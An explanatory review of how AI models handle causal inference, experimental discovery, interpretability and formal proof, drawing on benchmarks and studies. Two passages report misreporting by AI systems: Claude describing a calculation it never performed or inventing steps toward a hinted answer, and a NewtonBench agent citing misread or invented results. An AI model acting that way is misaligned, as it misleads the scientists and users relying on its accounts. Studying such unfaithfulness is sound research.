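Both models also abstained on the same two of the four versions of a front-door problem, although the effect was identifiable in all four. So the wording had its largest effects on whether the models answered at all, which was also what separated the models on the main exams. The test was small, with two models and one attempt per story, and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1.

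Testing models on premises that contradict familiar facts is another way to separate recall from reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models often reverted to real-world assumptions when a premise conflicted with what they had learned. The premise drift in Wang and colleagues' own results looks like the same problem, and it was rarest in the highest-scoring model.

Habits of language can also mislead a model. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which older GPT models often reported a causal link between two events in a text when there was none. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with words like "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models sometimes erred the other way and answered that a text contained too little information when it contained enough, perhaps because fine-tuning had made their answers more cautious.

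Recall of facts alone can't explain the results of CausalDS, because most models answered nearly all of the identifiable yes-or-no questions correctly even though the diagrams and data were new. Many of the errors look more like recall of rules that work in many textbook exercises. One such rule is that an effect is identifiable if there is a valid instrument, which fails in the irrigation scene. Another is that an effect is not identifiable if there is a hidden common cause, which fails in the smoking example. In 61% of the reasoning errors that Leban and colleagues traced, the mistake was already present when the model first named a method or said whether the effect was identifiable.

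## Can AI agents find causes by choosing their own experiments?

The agents in CausalDS had to work with the tables they received, so some of their questions had no answer. An agent that runs its own experiments can avoid this limit. In the earlier example of two genes, switching X on in twenty cells showed whether X affects Y. But the biologist already suspected X. If she had 25 candidates and could turn each one up or down, she would have 50 possible experiments that change one candidate. If the remedy requires changing two at once, there are 1,200 combinations, and she still has to decide how large each change should be.

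She could save time by changing many things at once. But a harmful change might then cancel a helpful one, and even a good result wouldn't show which change caused it.

### A greenhouse with a hidden fault

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents handle this kind of search. In the repair task, the output of a simulated production system has fallen, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix. A hidden structural causal model generates all the results. The agent gets a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. In each experiment, it can either measure 400 units as they currently run or set any combination of controls and see what happens to 400 new units. It can also analyse the data with Python.

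In one of these worlds, a greenhouse irrigates at 12.1 pulses a day, but the best setting is 25.6. The wrong setting causes a micronutrient problem that damages the leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can't measure the problem itself, but it can measure dead leaf tissue, which is a sign of it. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause, and three other controls lower the yield above a certain dose. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because of a confounder, the group in which the plants were planted. Setting irrigation to 25.6 pulses raises a typical unit's weekly yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre.

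The researchers score a recommended fix a by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$B(a) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{U(a) - U(\varnothing)}{U(a^*) - U(\varnothing)}\right).$$

Here U(a) is the expected true output after the fix, U(∅) is the output with no change, and a* is the best fix that the researchers' own search found. A fix passes at 0.9, which in the greenhouse means a yield of roughly 1,005 grams. Reaching that yield can require quite an exact dose. If the loss were proportional to the distance from the best setting, only settings between about 24.3 and 27.0 pulses would pass. An agent that tried 40 pulses would see a slightly lower yield than before and might rule out irrigation.

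The agent must also explain the fault by naming the signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the misleading correlates and stating whether raising each important control helps or harms. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

They tested 12 models on 54 worlds, six for each of nine causal structures. GPT-6 Astra passed both checks in 43% of worlds, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with public weights stayed below 4%. The next table shows how often the three leading models found a working fix, whether or not they could explain it. The figures for Opus 5.5 come from a larger set of 540 worlds.

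| What makes the world difficult | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| The observational records are a biased selection | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause (the greenhouse) | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| One control improves the reported output but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
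| The effect peaks at a middle dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. The GPT-6 models fixed at least half of the worlds in which two controls work in combination, so the need for two changes can't be the whole difficulty. When the causes are independent, perhaps the agent stops looking after fixing one because that already brings a clear improvement. If each cause accounts for half of the loss, that fix scores only 0.5. Similarly, in three of the subgroup worlds, Opus 5.5 worked out exactly whom to treat but left the second cause alone.

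### Where the investigations stopped

Because the simulator can compute the true effect of any setting, Chen and colleagues could grade every experiment as if it were the final recommendation. This shows how far each investigation got. The figures are percentages of the 54 worlds, from each model's first run:

| Model | Tested an important control on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the fault |
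|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Opus 5.5 often failed early, by never testing an important control in isolation or by testing it only in the wrong direction. The GPT-6 models got past that point in almost nine out of ten worlds, and their failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Agents that ran a working fix went on to recommend it 95% of the time. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account of the cause, which a scientist would need even if a greenhouse manager might not.

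The agents also had trouble keeping track of results. At each turn, an agent saw only its latest result and its own notes from the turn before, although its code could still read all the data. When the researchers showed Astra the full history instead, its acceptance rate rose from 41% in the first run to 56%, higher than in any of its three ordinary runs. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 4% to 19%. Opus 5.5 fixed more worlds with the full history but explained hardly any more of them, and Sol did not improve. Opus 5.5's acceptance rate also rose from 17% to 30% when it had 30 experiments instead of 15.

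Single runs are noisy, though. Sol's acceptance rates in three runs on the same worlds were 43%, 22% and 31%, so a ten-point gap between two models tested once is weak evidence that one is better.

### A short script with the same budget

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple script as a baseline. It measures the system once, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. The script fixed 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best agent. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8% and Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%.

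The script uses correlation only to choose what to test, and draws its conclusions from the experiments. This is sensible even in worlds designed to penalize acting on correlation directly. But the script could not explain the faults well, and it fixed none of the worlds with two independent causes or a subgroup-specific treatment. Its job was also easier than the agents' in one way, because it kept all its data in memory.

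The comparison is also hard on language models because Chen and colleagues gave the controls realistic names but assigned their roles at random, so that nobody could find the cause by knowing about greenhouses. This makes ACED a clean test of experimenting, but it removes a language model's main advantage over a script. In a real greenhouse, a model trained on a lot of agronomy could rule out many of the 25 controls before its first experiment. Real systems are also harder in some ways, because they change over time and instruments make errors, and ACED includes neither. The 12 models did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon.

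In ACED's other task, the agent is given a specific question, such as which treatment improves one outcome without harming another. The models ranked very differently on this task. With the best of three agent designs, Opus 5.5 scored 94%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90% and GPT-6 Astra 77%. So how well a model answers a causal question it is given is a poor guide to how well it will investigate a fault.

### Altered laws of physics

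Prior knowledge is of some use in *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) but can also mislead, because the benchmark changes the form of 12 known laws of physics, for instance by turning a square into a cube. An agent chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, receives the result and must work out the altered formula. In the harder tasks, the law is one part of a larger system, and the agent must isolate it using other equations it is given. There are 324 tasks.

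GPT-5 found the right formula in 75.9% of the tasks, but in only 40.3% of those that combined the most heavily altered laws with the most complex systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 16.7% of these harder tasks, and the other nine models each solved under 6%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence of what makes discovery hard than of what current models can do.

Even random measurement noise at a level of 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. As the noise increased, the model found the right formula less often, but its formulas predicted the numbers about equally well. As with Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law, good predictions did not show that the model had found the law.

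Access to Python helped weak models and hurt some strong ones. GPT-4.1 improved from 5.8% to 18.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used code to refine an early guess instead of looking for other formulas. Their evidence is correlational. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote fewer phrases like "what if" when it could run code.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer but lightweight model, fails on NewtonBench. The most common errors were claims that the agent's own data did not support, including misread and invented results. In about a quarter of the failures, the agent identified a conflict between the evidence and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The paper's remedy is a running record of every hypothesis and the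 experiments that support or contradict it, which the agent must review before submitting an answer. This raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% relative to the best alternative method (an increase from 50% to 60% would be about that size). Like the full history in ACED, it suggests that poor records contribute to some agents' failures as much as poor ideas do.

Another option is to have the model propose formulas while a program chooses the measurements, as Mandve and Fernando (2026) did with GPT-4.1 in *Explore, Then Commit*. On tasks of medium difficulty, this took 8.9 measurements on average, compared with 43.0 when the model chose them. The average prediction error fell from 0.626 to 0.149 on a logarithmic scale, and the share of correct formulas rose slightly, from 37.5% to 43.1%.

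The model found 10 of 24 laws when the program measured where the proposed formulas disagreed most, and 11 when the program picked measurements at random, so targeting disagreements was not the reason for the extra correct formulas. The program also began every task by varying one input at a time and gave the model an automatic analysis of the results, which may have mattered more.

### Do agents learn from their results?

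An agent can pick good experiments by relying on what it has read, without learning anything from the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested for this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* by giving some agents false results. The agents were looking for "hits", genes with a strong effect on some property of a cell, and could test 128 genes in each of five rounds. After each round, some agents received the real results, while others received results that were useless because they had been shuffled among the genes.

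Shuffling the experimental results made no consistent difference across five datasets and three models. In a search for genes that affect an immune signal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 59 hits with real results and 58 with shuffled ones. Random choice would have found about 23, so the model's knowledge of biology was useful, but the results added almost nothing. On most datasets, standard statistical methods for choosing experiments found more hits than the agents did with two small open models.

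Newer models do use their experimental results. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on images of cells, with ten rounds of 100 genes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.3 hits on average with real results, 20.4 with none and 18.4 with shuffled ones. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, gained almost nothing from real results, partly because up to 45% of the genes it proposed were not on the list of available ones. Wainrib and colleagues conclude that a model must reach a certain level of ability before it can learn from its results. But the agents' prompt also listed the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes. Related genes often have similar names, so the program that compiled this list had already done part of the learning.

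The gain was much smaller in a broader test by the drug company Genentech. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, used 20 experiments in which biologists had switched off genes across the whole genome. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as random choice when it saw its results, and 4.38 times as many when it didn't. It did well in the early rounds and then levelled off. The researchers also trained a small network on 1,349 past experiments to choose the next genes from the results so far. This network scored 4.83 on its own. The best method used a language model for the first three rounds and the network after that, and it scored 5.67. Training the network on more past experiments kept improving it, but making it larger hardly helped.

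Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested choosing measurements separately from other kinds of help. Claude Opus 5 assisted a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein, using 96 new measurements in each of six rounds. Claude improved the predictions when it adjusted the program's settings and left the choice of measurements to a fixed rule. When Claude chose how to select the measurements, Zeng and Luo found no advantage over fixed rules. They also did not find that advice after every round was better than a single recommendation at the start, although the study was too small to show that the two are equally good.

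All four studies looked up the results in existing datasets, so no agent had to cope with a failed experiment or wait weeks for an answer. A live laboratory would add those difficulties. It would also test learning more cleanly, because a model's training data may include published experiments but not one that nobody has run yet.

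## Can looking inside a model show what its predictions rest on?

Most of the experiments so far judged models by their outputs. Researchers can also record every number a neural network computes on the way to an output, change one of them, and let the calculation continue, which nobody can do with a cell or a storm. Working out what the numbers represent is hard, because a single layer may produce hundreds or thousands of them for every word, gene or amino acid.

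### Attention weights

Most foundation models are transformers. In each layer, a transformer updates its description of token i (a word, an amino acid or a gene, for instance) by adding

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a list of numbers that the layer computes from token j. The *attention weight* $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much of $v_j$ goes into the update, and the weights for one token add up to 1. A layer usually has several such sets of weights, called *heads*.

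Attention weights are popular because they are easy to read. In a cell model, they form a table of genes against genes, which looks like a map of which gene regulates which. They often match real biology. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strongest weights in protein models connect amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. But a weight shows only where information came from. If the value vector $v_j$ is close to zero, or later layers ignore the update, even a large weight makes little or no difference to the output.

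*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tests whether attention in scGPT and Geneformer reveals gene regulation, using 37 analyses and four cell types. The central analysis uses an experiment in which biologists silenced genes one at a time in leukaemia cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by the Geneformer attention weights linking them to it. The scores below give the chance that a ranking places a random gene whose activity changed above a random gene whose activity stayed the same, so guessing would score 0.5.

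| Basis of the ranking | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Plain correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| The ranked gene's variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Its variance, average activity and share of zero counts | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| The same three properties plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

The three simple properties describe a gene on its own, with no information about which other gene the biologists silenced. They work because some genes respond to almost any perturbation, which is also why the average response was so hard to beat as a prediction. In retinal cells, attention did better than correlation, but its score fell to 0.568 when Kendiukhov compared only genes with similar values of the three properties. Kendiukhov concludes that attention mostly reflects which genes are active together and adds no distinctive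 signal about regulation. Still, the attention weights in late layers match a database of known regulators and their targets fairly well, with a score of 0.75.

Kendiukhov also removed heads from Geneformer. Removing the 50 heads (out of 324) that best matched the database of known regulators made no significant difference, with a score of 0.701 compared with 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. This could mean that the "regulatory" heads do nothing special, or it could be a result of how the score was measured. The baseline of 0.704 is the score of the attention weights in layer 13, which later layers cannot change, and the heads that match known regulation tend to be in late layers. If the scores after removal also came from layer 13, removing many of these heads could not have affected them.

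A bigger gap, which Kendiukhov acknowledges, is the lack of a positive control, meaning a case of known causal regulation that the method has been shown to detect. Without one, a negative result could be due to a flaw in the test. The result also covers only attention, and the model could store information about regulation elsewhere.

### Readable but unused

A *probe*, a simple predictor trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activity, can search anywhere in the network. Its weakness is that a quantity can be readable without having any influence on the output. Suppose a model receives a pendulum's length L in metres and the weight m of its bob in kilograms. At some layer its internal activity consists of two numbers, $h_1 = \sqrt{L}$ and $h_2 = m$, and the final layer computes the period in seconds as

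$$T = 2.006\,h_1 + 0 \times h_2.$$

A probe would recover the bob's weight perfectly from $h_2$, but the predicted period doesn't depend on weight. A researcher has to intervene on the model to find this out. Changing $h_2$ from 1 to 5 leaves the predicted period at 2.006 seconds, while changing $h_1$ from 1 to 1.5 raises it to 3.009 seconds.

A probe can even recover a quantity that the model never received. In the workshop that fits heavier bobs to longer rods, a probe could work out the weight from $h_1$ alone. The force that probes can read from the orbit models raises a similar doubt, because a probe can calculate an acceleration from three positions. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, since the model may contain the information in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read. A more powerful probe might find it, but might also do the calculation itself.

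Internal interventions are stronger evidence because a trained network is one of the few systems whose complete structural causal model is known. Researchers have every equation and can set any variable. They still have to choose sensible values, because an intervention can push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and its output is then little evidence of how it behaves in normal use.

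### Four criteria for an oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, combined probes and interventions to find out how small transformers predict a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. The model receives the weight's position x and velocity v at a series of moments and predicts both for the next one, a time Δt later. An exact rule exists:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{n+1}\\ v_{n+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_n\\ v_n\end{pmatrix},$$

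where ω sets how fast the weight bounces. Mathematicians call the square block of numbers a matrix exponential. A model could also use one of two textbook approximations. The Taylor method adds a series of corrections to the last state, and the linear multistep method combines several earlier states with their rates of change. Each method needs its own intermediate quantity, which is neither an input nor an output, so researchers can look for that quantity inside the network.

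Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers of different sizes and applied four criteria to them. The first three rows show the best fit or correlation they found. The last row shows the share of models that still did better than guessing after the researchers replaced part of each model's internal activity with a version rebuilt from the quantity alone.

| Criterion | Kind of evidence | Matrix exponential | Taylor | Multistep |
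|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the quantity | Correlational | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Models that represent it better also predict better | Correlational | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| It accounts for much of the variation in some part of the activity | Weak causal | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Intervening on it has the expected effect | Strong causal | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The probe results alone could have supported all three methods. The interventions favoured the matrix exponential much more clearly, with errors about ten times smaller than for the other two. Kantamneni and colleagues then created artificial activity from the matrix exponential alone. Probes read the other two methods' quantities from this activity about as well as from the real models. Those quantities are therefore probably by-products, readable because they are mathematically related to the one the models use.

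A warm-up task gave a similar result. The researchers trained 25 transformers to infer a number w from examples of y = wx and then apply it to a new x. Probes could read w from most of the larger models. But when the researchers tried to set w to 0.5 inside each network, the output changed as intended in only four of the 25 and partly in another five.

In this case, a transformer seems to have found an exact rule, and its predictions also held up at frequencies outside the training range. The case is modest, because the data had no noise and the networks were tiny. With friction added, the best probe result for the matrix exponential fell from 0.84 to 0.54, and the share of variation it explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. The paper gives no intervention results for the version with friction. Kantamneni and colleagues advise caution about how far the finding generalises. The criteria also require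 a list of candidate methods, which is very hard to write for a cell, though easy for a spring.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such list. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the model's internal activity. Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement called *superposition*. For instance, two neurons can store three concepts in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), provided that only one concept occurs at a time. The first neuron then responds to all three concepts, so it can't be labelled with just one of them.

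The autoencoder rewrites the activity x as a sum over a much larger set of features,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature i, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but allows only a few features to be active at once, either through a penalty or through a fixed limit. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would recover the three directions. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

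In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied the method to ESM-2, a foundation model trained on protein sequences. They expanded the 320 neurons in each layer into 10,240 features and compared these with 433 kinds of expert annotation in the protein database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 single neurons. The features covered up to 143 kinds of annotation, while the neurons covered 15. As a control, they shuffled the model's parameters and repeated the procedure. Some features still matched individual amino acids, but none matched a biological annotation, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned in training.

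Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature, which marks a short pattern called a Nudix box, was highly active on a protein that has no Nudix box listed in Swiss-Prot but does in another database. Reviewers of *InterPLM* asked whether an ordinary search for similar sequences would also have found this. Bigger models also yield more recognisable features. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports matches for 233 of 476 concepts in the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, and for 72 or 95 in the 8-million-parameter version, depending on the type of autoencoder.

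A match is still only a correlation, so Simon and Zou tested for an effect using glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen. When they artificially activated a "periodic glycine" feature at a single position, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability three positions further along. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers activated them. This is good evidence that ESM-2 uses the periodic features, but the test covered only three features and a very simple pattern. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports a broader result, though it is correlational. Mutations that silenced one of the model's named features at more positions were associated with greater loss of protein function in laboratory tests.

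A feature's name can also fail to fit new data. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature that its developers associated with viral DNA in bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding such DNA, reports that this feature marked the right regions cleanly in some genomes but was active in the wrong places in others.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) returned to the cell models with this method and extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. Nearly every available feature ended up in use, so these totals reflect the autoencoder sizes Kendiukhov chose in advance, not how much the models learned. The more informative result is that about half of Geneformer's features matched known groups of genes, such as those for cell division or DNA repair.

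The model also uses these features. Kendiukhov switched off 50 of them, one at a time, in a middle layer of Geneformer. In the median case, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the feature's own group as for other genes. Kendiukhov then used data from real cells in which biologists had silenced one of 48 *transcription factors*, proteins that control the activity of other genes. If the model had learned gene regulation, the features linked to a factor's known targets should have responded more than other features. They did for three of the 48 factors, and for five after Kendiukhov retrained the autoencoder on cells from several tissues.

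Geneformer's features passed tests that intervene on the model by switching features off, but mostly failed tests that intervene on the cell by silencing genes. An inspection can therefore correctly identify what a prediction rests on and still reveal nothing about how the cell works, if the prediction rests on genes that tend to be active together.

### Storms that look alike

Inspection can also show that a model has discarded an important distinction. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) tested for this in general-purpose image models such as DINOv3 and CLIP. Their benchmark, TC-Bench, pairs infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024 with records of each storm's central pressure. They left the image models unchanged and trained linear probes to estimate the pressure from the models' internal activations.

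The models did well on a standard test of distribution shift, in which the probe is trained on records from all weather agencies but one and tested on the one left out. But switching agencies mostly changes the region and the reporting habits, not the physics. Yao and colleagues also sorted the storms by strength and found that the errors rose sharply below 980 hectopascals, where a cyclone has usually formed a clear eye. Storms at 905 and 915 hectopascals look almost the same from above, and the models represented them almost identically.

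To measure this merging, the researchers calculated how many independent directions the activity varies in,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction i. If the activity varies equally in ten directions, each share is 0.1 and N is 10. If nearly all the variation lies along one of them, it is close to 1. In DINOv3, the strongest of the models, this number fell by about 60% for intense storms.

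For a given central pressure, storms near the equator have stronger winds than storms farther from it, because the effect of the Earth's rotation is weaker there. The wind speeds that probes read from the models also misjudged this difference, by about 20% for moderate storms and about 55% for intense ones.

The models probably make larger errors on intense storms because training on everyday images did not require them to keep such fine differences between clouds. The images seem to contain the needed information, since a network that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch on the same images made smaller errors on intense storms. More powerful probes did not close the gap between moderate and intense storms. Yao and colleagues do not claim that image models can't learn these differences, and further training might well help. Their result applies to people who use an existing model without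 further training because it passed the usual tests, which contain few intense storms.

### What language models write about their own reasoning

Asking a language model for its reasons is much easier than looking inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares such an explanation with the model's actual computation. The researchers replaced the network's activity with interpretable features and traced how these influence one another. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model for its time (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

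When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer and another works out the last digit exactly. Together, they give 95. But when a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing the calculation. Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that places numbers on circles, like hours on a clock.

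The school method at least gives the right answer. In a worse case, researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily compute. It sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one when they traced its internal steps. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to the hinted answer. For the square root of 0.64, by contrast, the written steps matched the internal ones.

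Written reasoning is sometimes accurate, but a reader can't tell when. Tracing the model's internal computation can help, particularly when combined with interventions. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the answer became "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step. But Anthropic reports that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that each prompt took a person a few hours to analyse. Failing to find a cosine calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding the Texas features.

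An agent's written account of its analysis is still worth reading, because it contains claims that a scientist can check. If the agent writes that it removed three outliers, the scientist can look at the code to see whether it did, but not why it chose those three.

### Do scientists need the mechanism?

Methods for looking inside a model are so laborious and incomplete that they may not be worth the effort. Scientists could instead test a model thoroughly and use it wherever it has proved reliable. Cai and colleagues propose something close to this for biology. They want every model to come with an explicit *knowledge boundary* that tells users which inputs and tasks it can safely be used for, and in which circumstances. Inside the boundary, it needn't matter how the model works. They point out that AlphaFold predicts many structures accurately without necessarily having learned the physics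 of folding.

There is a reasonable case for relying on testing alone. A test measures what users care about, while the findings of an inspection may have no bearing on it. Geneformer's attention weights looked like a map of gene regulation, and it took comparisons with real experiments to show how little they add. Even a perfect account of a model's internals would need such comparisons, because the model could be using a false rule. Scientists also rely on many things that work for unknown reasons, including some drugs.

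Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue instead that prediction alone is not scientific discovery. They use a classic example from philosophy. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations are equally accurate, but only the first explains anything. Someone who knows the mechanism knows that a longer pole will lengthen the shadow, but that stretching the shadow with a second lamp will not change the pole. In their view, a good explanation is a small set of mechanisms that people can reuse and combine for many phenomena, including ones nobody has observed yet.

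This argument matters in practice because a knowledge boundary summarises past tests, while scientists often want to know about untested conditions just outside it, such as a stronger storm, a new drug or a gene that nobody has silenced. The image models in TC-Bench passed a respectable test but failed on the storms that do the most damage. More tests would have found this failure only if somebody had thought to sort the storms by pressure, which took some knowledge of the physics.

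Posner and colleagues expect little from inspecting today's models. They write that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and the orbit experiments suggest to them that there is often no mechanism inside to find. They propose instead to build models out of reusable mechanisms from the start, but this approach has not yet matched the accuracy of ordinary training on proteins or weather.

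How much a model's mechanism matters depends on how its predictions will be used. A chemist who ranks new molecules for a familiar binding pocket can test a hundred of them and learn how far to trust the ranking. For a treatment that changes two genes at once in a type of cell nobody has studied, there are no past results to check, so a reason to expect the prediction to hold would be very useful. Inspecting the model can currently provide such a reason only rarely, and it came closest for a frictionless spring, where people already knew the law.

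## How do models with these limits make scientific discoveries?

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. On 16 October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Two days later, OpenAI had a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and implies that the most extreme focusing of waves must be brief. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), both proofs existed within a day in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers.

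Lean has also confirmed an OpenAI proof from September that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, and a December counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers go further and state that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

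These systems are language models, or agents built on them, like those that misjudged which causal effects are identifiable and often failed to find hidden faults by experiment. They can still make discoveries largely because of how researchers can check their answers.

### Finding and checking

Answers to the logic puzzle behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis are easier to check than to find. The puzzle gives a long formula whose variables can each be true or false, and asks for values that make the whole formula true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible choices, but checking one only requires reading through the formula. The refutation means that these puzzles can be solved faster than most experts believed. But as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, it doesn't establish that P equals NP, so there may still be problems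 whose answers are quick to check but slow to find.

Proofs are also easier to check than to find. Finding one can take a century, but Lean's kernel, the program that does the final checking, only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and it rejects any step that doesn't, even if it sounds right.

With such a checker, even a very unreliable source of ideas can be useful. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is correct. In 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

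$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95,$$

and the checker throws away all the wrong ones. Now suppose that the checker is a laboratory test that recognises every correct idea but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 3,000 ideas, it would pass about 153, of which only three would be correct.

OpenAI's largest release of mathematics fits this pattern. In early October, the company published results on 372 (about 9%) of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The model's failed attempts used only computing time, and each published result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT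 Pro use.

Lean can't guarantee that somebody has translated the original problem correctly, so a valid proof may still prove the wrong statement. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out for Alpöge's proof, which has 17 million lines. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Within about a day, two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result.

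### Why the usual limits matter less in mathematics

A hidden confounder can't invalidate a proof, because the argument can use only what the definitions and axioms contain. Distribution shift can't make a theorem false, since the theorem holds for every case it covers. Readers can find out what the result depends on without looking inside the model, because the proof contains every step.

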